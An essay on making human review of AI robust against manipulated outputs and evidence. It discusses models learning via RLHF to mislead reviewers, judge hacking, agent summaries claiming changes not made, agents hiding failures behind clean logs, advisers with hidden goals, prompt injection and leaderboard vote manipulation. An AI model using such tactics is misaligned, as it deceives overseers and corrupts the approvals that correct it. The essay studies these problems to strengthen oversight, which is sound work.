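# Making human review of AI robust when outputs and evidence can be manipulated

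## What is being reviewed, by whom, and who can interfere

Human-in-the-loop evaluation is any process in which the verdict of a person, the reviewer, decides whether an AI output, action or system is accepted, rewarded or ranked. Reviewers usually also see evidence about the output, such as logs, explanations, summaries, test results and sources. Some of this evidence comes from the system under review, and some passes through people who want a favourable verdict. An adversary here is any person or system that gains from a wrong verdict and can shape what the reviewer sees. The open problem is how to keep verdicts reliable when an adversary can manipulate both the output and the evidence.

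### Where human verdicts count

Companies that build language models use human verdicts to train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and training pushes the first model toward answers that the second scores highly. The raters are typically paid annotators inside managed production systems, often crowdworkers or contractors, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), and their working conditions can change which answers they reward. Even honest raters give noisy verdicts. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from their data, and the majority view on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

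Members of the public also review AI outputs on the website Arena, where they compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes feed a leaderboard. The company counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes by June 2026. Under its earlier name, LMArena, it told visitors that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release.

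Third, people review actions to permit them: AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks in many steps, often ask a person before they run a command or change a file. In audits and incident investigations, someone reconstructs afterwards what a system did and decides whether it broke a rule, with little besides the record to go on. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed its application to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product law.

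### One code change, from output to consequence

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to stop an online shop from charging some customers twice. The agent works for twenty minutes, edits six files and submits the change for approval as a pull request. A colleague has to decide whether to accept it. She sees a diff (a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code), a log of the test run, and a summary that the agent wrote.

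The output is the new code. The diff and the test log are captured evidence, and the diff is the stronger of the two. The version-control system computes the diff from the files themselves, so the agent cannot misdescribe the changes, although it can make the diff very long. The log covers only the tests that somebody chose to run, and the agent may have written some of them. Neither shows everything the agent did. The diff would look the same if the agent had also opened a file of passwords. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, and found that practitioners understand agents mostly through what they can observe and review, while data use and other behind-the-scenes activity remain unclear to them.

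An AI's summary of its work can also mislead reviewers. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found that 1.7% had descriptions that clearly did not match the code. Among the full and partial mismatches they classified by hand, the most common fault (45.4%) was claiming changes that had not been made. Their automatic measure found only about half of the clear mismatches in a hand-labelled sample, so the true rate may be higher. Developers accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest. This is mildly reassuring, but the study does not show whether reviewers noticed the false descriptions or simply disliked the code.

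*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 56% inspected diffs, 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. These are self-reports from a volunteer sample, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the finding that developers who review code carefully are often less careful about approving actions.

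A reviewer's verdict may be one of several, and the rule for combining them determines how many people an adversary has to fool. A software project might require a second approval, or might accept any change that passes its tests and has one person's approval. Arena turns many votes into a ranking, and RLHF turns many ratings into a reward.

Finally, the shop installs the code and real customers pay through it. A team can usually restore an earlier version of the code, but it cannot take back a payment or a leaked password, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollback may be impossible where an agent's actions are irreversible. The agent's developer may also collect the approval as a sign of success and train on it.

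### The reviewer under strain

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way developers now build agents hinders human oversight, and that long use of AI then erodes the skills oversight needs. They say checking final outputs is not enough, because an agent can do damage before it finishes and nobody can list all its possible failures before release. Somebody therefore has to supervise the agent while it runs, usually the user, who also has a job to finish. The agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than a person can read them, so people fall back on quick judgement. They accept a suggestion because a machine made it (automation bias), or because they saw it before forming a view of their own (anchoring).

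*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reported problems with agents partly to user review. Some users had turned off approval prompts, and others had approved commands when the prompt did not show how their files would be affected. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. Some participants could write standing rules in advance, and most of their rules required the agent to ask them first. In this group, participants approved 133 of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went through at the time the agent proposed them.

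Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 hired testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published this to defend replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers may have cared less than they would at work because the projects weren't their own. Still, a fall of that size within one session is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

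The second half of the argument goes back to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator must take over in the rare cases that demand the most skill. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a feedback loop in which a tired reviewer approves whatever reads fluently, the developer treats the approval as success, and training yields summaries that are more confident and easier to skim but uninformative.

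The support here is weaker. It consists of older research on automation, self-reports and some early studies of AI users, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the loop "potential". The decline that Anthropic measured happened over hours, so it is not evidence about skills lost over years. One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents place a heavier load on users, who must authorise actions rather than evaluate search results. That seems right, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

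Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Anthropic's usage data give this some support. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests, so people can evidently push back when the question is worth asking. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection, but they also want reviewers to record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, take breaks and rotate, keep practising the underlying work unaided, and have no stake in approval.

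### Who can interfere

Tired reviewers make mistakes even without an adversary, but an adversary can exploit those mistakes. What an adversary can do depends on which parts of the review process it can access. Classifying adversaries by access is more useful than classifying them by motive, because a defence blocks a route of attack regardless of who wanted to use it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) classifies adversaries by access in research funding. Its threat model separates applicants, who control only what they submit, from insiders who could alter a score afterwards and from a hosting company with access to the machines.

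A model that training has shaped to win approval can mislead reviewers through anything it writes, which in the shop's case means the code, any tests it adds, the summary and its answers to questions. It can do this without intending to deceive. If reviewers reward fixes that look finished, training favours such fixes, and some of them will be wrong but persuasive. The model normally cannot tamper with the diff or another person's vote.

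An outside attacker has no access to the shop's systems but can plant content where an AI will read it, such as a web page or a bug report. If the agent treats that content as an instruction, the attacker can use all of the agent's access. If a separate AI tool reads the same content when preparing the summary, the attacker can influence the summary too.

The developer who wants a good result may be the company that sells the agent or a colleague facing a deadline. This developer chooses which version, which tests and which of several runs the reviewer sees, and so can mislead the reviewer without showing anything false. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes earlier findings that large developers could test models privately on Arena's leaderboard and report only the best performers. Because scores depend partly on luck, the best of many tries tends to look better than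 it is. A developer who also runs the servers can falsify the record itself.

A dishonest rater can falsify only the verdicts submitted from their own accounts, but that can be enough to change a leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) cites research in which a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top rankings on Chatbot Arena. The paper credits the site with substantial safeguards, including bot protection and limits on votes per IP address, but also cites studies in which adversarial users targeted particular models cheaply.

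### Two errors, two guarantees, and the trouble with averages

A reviewer can go wrong in two ways. False acceptance means approving an output or claim that is wrong or harmful. False rejection means refusing one that is right. A reviewer can drive either to zero by ignoring the evidence: rejecting everything prevents all false acceptances, and approving everything prevents all false rejections. A useful process has to limit both, and two guarantees express this:

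- Soundness: for every strategy open to the adversary, P(accept | claim is false) ≤ ε, where ε is an error rate chosen in advance.
- Completeness: P(accept | claim is true and honestly presented) ≥ c, where c is a stated probability close to 1.

Soundness must hold for every strategy, while average accuracy is measured only over the cases that happened to arrive, so it can be excellent even when soundness is absent. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a user who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time but has a false acceptance rate of 100%. Anthropic's report that users approve 97% of permission prompts therefore does not by itself prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. The test with a planted command is far more informative, because the testers' false acceptance rate was 86.4% even though nobody had tried to disguise the command.

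Averages also hide where the errors are. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found consistently high similarity between agents' descriptions and their code, and Gong and colleagues' overall error rate of 1.7% is consistent with this. But their rate ranged from 0.4% for one agent to 8.7% for another, and reached 13.7% for the second agent's changes to tests. Honest work is spread across all of these cases, while an adversary who can choose will pick the one with the highest error rate. The adversary can also choose when to act, such as after the reviewer's fiftieth prompt.

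An adversary can also try more than once. If each false claim has a probability ε of getting through and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 5% and twenty attempts, that is 64%. A bound on the error rate of a single verdict therefore gives little protection unless something also limits retries or penalizes the adversary for rejected claims.

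### Five requirements

For a verdict to deserve trust under these conditions, five things have to hold:

1. The reviewer can check the output, given the time and knowledge she has.
2. The evidence is complete and authentic.
3. Whatever helps the reviewer, such as an AI summary, is trustworthy.
4. The combined verdict survives some bad reviewers.
5. Somebody has tested the whole process under attack, with an attacker who knows the defences.

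None of these guarantees the others. The colleague at the shop may be able to confirm that the fix stops double charges but not know that the agent read the password file, because nobody recorded it. Even with a complete and authentic log, she may face ten thousand lines, rely on the summary instead, and repeat its errors. An accurate summary doesn't help if the reviewer has decided to approve regardless. Adding reviewers helps with that problem, but three honest people who read the same falsified log will make the same mistake. The grant-review design has a similar limit. Its architecture protects the evaluation from tampering, but it relies mainly on a policy of keeping the model and its scoring rubric confidential to stop applicants from tailoring proposals to the model's biases.

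Testing cannot replace the other four either, because finding a vulnerability does not fix it. The kind of test also matters a great deal. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a defence for AI systems that review scientific manuscripts. The defence identified many hidden instructions and moved scores back toward normal when the attacks were fixed, but it became less effective once the attacker could adapt to it.

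## Outputs that win approval without being correct

A reviewer may approve an output because it is correct or because she makes a mistake in judging it. Training a model to win approval, or keeping the highest-rated of several attempts, therefore also selects for whatever causes those mistakes. The result is judge hacking, in which an output wins approval by exploiting the reviewer's errors rather than by being correct.

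### Why approval rewards persuasive mistakes

Suppose a model answers questions and a reviewer approves or rejects each answer. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, t the chance that she approves a correct answer, and f the chance that she approves a wrong one (her false acceptance rate). The approval rate is then:

A = p·t + (1 − p)·f

Training a model on reviewer approval rewards anything that raises the approval rate (A), including more correct answers, clearer presentation of correct answers, and more convincing wrong answers. Suppose 50% of answers are correct (p), and the reviewer approves 80% of correct answers (t) and 40% of wrong ones (f). The reviewer then approves 60% of all answers. If training raises f to 65% and changes nothing else, approval rises to 72.5%. Raising p to about 81% instead would produce the same approval rate, so the developer cannot tell the two cases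 apart from approval data alone.

In the formula, each extra point of correctness adds t − f points to approval, and each extra point of false acceptance adds 1 − p. Correctness therefore adds little when the reviewer can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and convincing errors add most on hard tasks, where most answers are wrong. As f rises, the gain from correctness shrinks (from 0.40 to 0.15 per point in the example), which strengthens the incentive to persuade.

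In the online shop, suppose the agent's fix blocks any second payment of the same amount within five minutes. The reviewer tries the obvious case, sees that the duplicate charge is gone, and approves. The fix also blocks customers who mean to buy the same thing twice, but she never tested for that. Training on thousands of approvals like hers would give the agent no incentive to handle intentional repeat purchases.

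None of this proves that models learn to fool people in practice. Many known examples of reward hacking look ridiculous to people, who reject them. For example, a summarising model can earn a high automatic score with barely readable text. To do harm, an exploit has to work on the human reviewer as well as on the automatic reward used in place of human judgment during training.

### The first careful demonstration

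Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using ordinary training methods and no instruction to deceive. They trained a model on each of two tasks for which they knew the right answers, and paid people to judge its outputs before and after training.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens) and argued for its choice. The 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide. In the programming task, a model wrote a short program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience could write and run their own tests and had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

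Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two rewards, one based on people's verdicts on this task and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts, so they simulated a hurried reviewer by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. The simulated verdicts correlated with real reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between reviewers.

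Approval rose in all three set-ups while correctness barely moved:

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

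The researchers calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. Reduced reviewer effort doesn't explain it either. Reading reviewers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programming reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of reviewers got worse, depending on the set-up.

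The trained reading model invented statistics and picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. The untrained model did some of this too, but some of its inventions were nonsensical or irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Training removed these mistakes, which had made wrong answers easier to spot. Training also made programs harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's clearer program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the reviewer's first test.

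Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward that was given only for correct answers. These models were correct more often and, when they were wrong, misled reviewers far less often. This comparison makes the study convincing because it shows that the models could have improved at the task, and that the problem came from the mismatch between the reward and correctness rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

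These figures cannot be assumed to hold for today's systems. The models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and the reviewers on the reading task had an error rate of 42.9% from the start, not much better than tossing a coin. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so they had to take part of the argument on trust. Reviewers with several hours might do much better, but paid raters and Arena's voters do not have that long either, so the study imitates their position fairly well.

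Wen and colleagues tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead through ordinary training. A similar method had detected, with near-perfect accuracy, a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that became persuasive because people kept approving them.

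### How fast a judge gives way

Later work examines how quickly this happens and whether a better judge prevents it. One view is that the pace depends on the gap between judge and model, so a judge far ahead of the model takes longer to fool. Another is that it depends mostly on the judge's own quality, whichever model it faces. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compares these two views. Its judges are all language models, so it provides no direct evidence about human reviewers.

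Wang trained two small models to solve school maths problems, using a judge model's approval as the reward. Wang gave the judge the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and did not change the judge during training. Across twelve pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points, but the judge's acceptance of answers to those problems rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it. With one three-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of the smaller model's answers rose from 57% to 91% while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a one-billion-parameter judge, the same model's accuracy fell to 2% while acceptance reached 100%.

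As in the earlier study, Wang tested a perfect reward. It raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller one no detectable gain. The smaller model's lack of improvement is therefore not clear evidence against the judge, though the rise in accepted errors still is.

One of those errors was a simple addition mistake. A problem asked for the total number of pictures drawn by three people, and the model correctly worked out that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28, but it gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge in the study accepted the solution, and a person who skims for sound reasoning could easily accept it too.

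To measure pace, Wang calculated what share of the wrong answers that a judge would originally have rejected were now getting through:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

Here FPR is the current false acceptance rate and FPR₀ is the rate before training. Wang chose two comparisons in advance, and both went against the idea that the size of the judge's lead over its model determines how fast h rises. In one of them, the judge with the larger lead reached h = 0.5 after about 26 training steps, while the judge with the smaller lead took about 90. At 64 answers a step, that is roughly 1,650 graded answers for the first judge and 5,750 for the second.

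The final depth of the hacking followed the quality of the judge more closely. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training were fooled less by the end (a rank correlation of −0.69 across the pairings). Size was a poor guide. Among judges of seven to eight billion parameters, the final value of h ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 depending on the model family. With only twelve pairings, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the judge, so the question of pace remains open. No judge resisted the hacking. Even the best one accepted 47% of the smaller model's wrong answers by the end, up from 16% at first.

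Unlike these judges, which are frozen models, a human reviewer can notice that she keeps seeing the same trick. But she also gets tired, and RLHF trains against a model of her preferences, which a developer can query as often as necessary. Wang's experiment is closer to this training than to a person reading an answer.

### Following an honest agent

Reviewers can also go along with an AI system that has made no mistake. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The paper behind that post, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a randomised trial of this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention changes.

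Each participant spent about an hour with the coding agent Claude Code, estimating whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. They then recommended expanding or ending it. On the way they faced four decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs
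- whether to adjust for differences between farms at one point in time or compare their changes over time
- whether to cover all member farms or only the enrolled ones
- whether to weight farms equally or by how much they produce

For each participant and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and participants did not know this. The agent had to make the best honest case for that option. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the agent's instructions forbade falsifying data and told it to switch if the data clearly favoured the other option.

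Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched in 60% of cases. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

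The trial measures deference rather than error, because both options were reasonable. An analyst with an hour to finish might sensibly accept a competent assistant's suggestion in that situation. Many participants probably had no opinion to give up. According to KIberblick, the agent usually stated its preference before they had stated theirs, and on 39% of the decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, and just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The agent argued for one side more single-mindedly than it might in normal use. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

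Even so, the result means that an expert's signature proves less than it seems to. People usually read it as a second, independent judgement, but here it mostly followed the preference that a coin flip had assigned to the agent. An agent without an assigned preference isn't neutral either. When the researchers ran one, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts rely on the same agent, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. Asking them whether the AI influenced them would not reveal the problem, since their own accounts mostly left the agent out.

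An adversary could exploit this without lying. The effect of the agent's lean on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. But the preferences assigned on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues call that analysis exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, an adversary who controls the earlier decisions has much control over the final recommendation, and a reviewer who looks only for mistakes will find none.

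Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes another experiment from 2026, which did measure error. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues gave 233 people an AI adviser for everyday decisions such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Some of the advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. These misleading advisers raised the odds that people preferred that option by roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of participants still called one version of the misleading adviser helpful, and 78.9% said the same of a version with extra influence tactics. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward both versions for bad advice. The scenarios were hypothetical, though, and people may take more care with their own money.

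### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Scalable oversight methods help a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI system. The simplest method is to let the judge talk to the system. This looked promising in an early experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, where people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. They seemed to be cross-examining the model and catching its errors.

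Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those data and suggest a more mundane explanation, which is that participants answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the others. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. If questioning the model exposed its errors, they should have done better.

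A person who answers the questions she knows and copies a model on the rest can score well without checking any of the model's answers. Suppose she knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions and would otherwise guess, which makes her right 65% of the time on her own. The model is right 75% of the time, independently of what she knows. Their joint accuracy is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5%, which is higher than either achieves alone, yet she has accepted every error the model made on the questions she doesn't know. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, her contribution falls from 7.5 percentage points to 1.5, and it would fall further if the model learned the same things she knows.

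The reanalysis does not prove that people behaved this way. They may have asked more about the questions they found hardest, and done worse on those because they were hard. But the proposal is consistent with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues cite. It found that people working with AI did better than either alone when the people were stronger, and typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

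Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. The first recruited 192 people and used questions that needed specialist knowledge, so that few could answer from memory. The model, a version of GPT-4, answered 75% of the questions correctly. All participants could talk to it, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but it did when the model was wrong. How much opposing arguments help, and when rhetoric outweighs them, depends on the design of the debate.

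In the second study, participants read long answers from the model and then searched the web to verify them. One group also received guidance from the model on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong, and the guidance did not help overall. This is discouraging because most people would advise a reviewer to search for independent sources. A search that starts from the model's answer tends to find material that agrees with it.

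Expertise appears to help people avoid accepting invalid AI work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals worked through a company's data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, so they finished less of it. The sample was small, and less skilled participants may also have delegated more, so the study can't show how much of the harm came from delegation itself. It does suggest that employers who count finished tasks will favour the people who check least.

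Human review can still stop an AI system that is working against it. In July 2026, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing pressed the maintainer of a real software project to accept a harmful change. A human maintainer refused the change, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

### Training models to be checkable

If models can learn to make errors hard to see, developers might instead train them to make errors easy to see. The best-known attempt is *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI. They worked on school maths problems and found that training a model only for correct final answers could make its solutions harder to follow. Their remedy was a game that they repeated over several rounds:

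1. A small model, the verifier, learns from solutions with known answers to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the helpful prover, earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A sneaky prover earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier then trains on these as well.

The reasoning is that a solution simple enough for a small model to check should also be simple enough for a person in a hurry. This was partly true. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, which improved completeness, but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's, which worsened soundness. The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds because it kept learning from the sneaky prover's attempts, while the human reviewers had no such training.

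In Wang's later experiment on the same kind of maths problem, the judge stayed fixed and the models learned to exploit it, which shows why the repeated rounds matter. A developer who rewards readability once, with a fixed measure, should expect the same outcome. A team could reward programs for having more helper functions and less tangled code, both of which Wen and colleagues measured, but an incorrect program can have both.

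The method also has drawbacks. Kirchner and colleagues found that models trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than models trained only to be correct. Having one model find the answer and a second rewrite it for the reader could reduce this loss. But the second model would have to be faithful to the first, because a rewrite that left out an awkward step would be worse than the original. Training the verifier also requires problems with known answers, which exist for school maths but not for policy recommendations or changes to large pieces of software, where the tests may be incomplete.

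Developers can also address this problem by improving the rewards. In the study by Wen and colleagues, rewarding only correct answers largely removed the harm. Developers can do this where a program can check the answer or where they can afford experts with unlimited time, and it seems foolish not to. But they ask people for approval mainly in cases where neither is available.

Judgement calls have no correct answer to reward, so the most an output can do is show where somebody made a choice. According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents mark decision points as they work, and either give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Turner thinks analysts can already get some of this by writing standing instructions that tell the agent to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. These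 measures take little effort and address the problem in the trial, where the agent rarely explained the case for the other option. However, the trial did not test them, and users who did not ask about alternatives may not read about them when the agent presents them.

All of these measures can make honest work easier to approve, but only if whoever trains or configures the model cooperates. A seller can train the model to persuade instead, and a reviewer cannot easily tell from a clear, well-organised answer which kind of training produced it. Making an output easier to check also cannot help with evidence the output leaves out.

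## Judging from incomplete or falsified evidence

Reviewers rarely see everything an AI system did. The colleague at the online shop reads a test log, works out what probably happened, and approves or rejects the work on that basis. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation, called partial observability, mathematically to find out what RLHF rewards in such cases. The model also covers reviewers who could look at everything but don't have time, like those who judged long passages for Wen and colleagues.

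### A model of the reviewer's inference

The model has four steps:

1. The system acts, which produces a full sequence of events s with a true value G(s).
2. The reviewer sees only an observation O(s), such as a log.
3. She forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which is the probability she gives to each sequence s′ that could lie behind that log.
4. She rates what she sees by the average value of those possible sequences: G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over s′.

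She compares two logs and is more likely to pick the one with the higher G_obs when the difference is larger. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it treats G_obs as the true value, G. With enough comparisons, it favours the policy π (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest J_obs(π), the average of G_obs over the runs that π produces. The developer wants the policy with the highest J(π), the average of G over those runs.

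Lang and colleagues split the reviewer's mistakes into two errors:

- Overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- Underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Writing Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ for their averages over a policy's runs gives:

J_obs(π) = J(π) + Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

A system can therefore earn better ratings by doing better work, by making reviewers overestimate it more, or by making them underestimate it less. The last of these sounds harmless, but it can cost more than it is worth. Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparison with a reference policy, π_ref:

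- Deceptive inflation: Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). Reviewers overestimate the system more, and its ratings rise.
- Overjustification: Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). Reviewers underestimate the system less, but the true value falls.

They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week and spends the whole hour going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan next steps. Neither definition requires an intention to mislead.

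Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. It compares a policy that is best by the ratings but not truly best with a truly best policy that the ratings do not put first. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation above, because the first policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J. Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must therefore be larger for it, so its Ē⁺ is higher, its Ē⁻ is lower, or both. The theorem identifies the direction in which RLHF goes wrong under these conditions, but not how often this happens or how much harm results.

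### A log that is always clean

Suppose the shop's agent succeeds at 60% of its tasks. The reviewer approves a clean log with probability 0.9 and never approves one with a visible error. If the agent logs honestly, an error appears whenever it fails, so its probability of approval is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If its log is clean even when it fails, that probability rises to 0.9.

To put this into the model, let a success be worth 1 and a failure 0, and treat the reviewer's 0.9 as her belief that a clean log means success:

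| | Honest logging | Log always clean |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, J | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average overestimation, Ē⁺ | 0 | 0.36 |
| Average underestimation, Ē⁻ | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Approval, J_obs | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The second agent shows deceptive inflation relative to the first. It does the same work, but the reviewer now approves 90% of its failures, so approved failures make up 36% of all its runs. Training would strongly favor it. An agent whose log is always clean earns 0.9 even if it never succeeds, so approval gives it no reason to improve. An honest agent would have to succeed every time to earn that much.

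Making the reviewer more suspicious does not remove the agent's incentive to hide failures. If she approves clean logs with probability r, honest logging earns 0.6r and the clean log earns r, which is more for any r above zero. Suspicion works only when a hidden failure looks different from a success. It worked in one simulation by Lang and colleagues, where an agent installed two pieces of software and could suppress error messages. A successful installation left a message and a suppressed failure left none, so a sufficiently suspicious reviewer made honest logging the better choice.

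Too much suspicion causes overjustification. Suppose another agent always succeeds, but its short log doesn't show this, and the reviewer assumes success only half the time. The agent could instead print a long log proving it succeeded, but reading it would reduce the value to the reviewer by 0.1. The short log then has a true value of 1 and a rating of 0.5, while the long log has a true value and a rating of 0.9. RLHF uses these ratings, so it trains the agent to print the long log, even though reviewers with little time might reasonably prefer the short one.

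### When the reviewer knows how the log is made

A reviewer who knows which agent she is dealing with can correct for its logging. A clean log from the honest agent always means success, so she rates it 1 and a log with an error 0, for an average of 0.6. A clean log from the other agent means success only 60% of the time, so she rates every log from it 0.6. Both agents now average 0.6, so the other agent gains nothing by hiding errors. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that J_obs equals J if the reviewer knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about its consequences, a case they call unrealistic.

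Even then, the honest log is far more useful to someone deciding which changes to install, because it lets her accept every success and reject every failure. If the log is always clean, she knows how often runs fail on average but not which ones failed, so she has to accept every change, reject every change, or choose at random.

Her knowledge also goes out of date. A belief of 0.9 is correct if one in six agents hides its errors, because the chance of success behind a clean log is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 1/6) = 0.9. But training on her approvals favours the agents that hide errors. As they spread, the correct belief falls toward 0.6, and she cannot detect this from the logs.

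The developer could instead correct for the reviewer's beliefs. Lang and colleagues changed the training to account for what a simulated reviewer believed on seeing each log. In three of four test cases, this produced the truly best policy where ordinary RLHF had not, although they attributed one of the three successes to luck. The corrected reward applies to what actually happened, so the training software must have the full record even if the reviewer never sees it.

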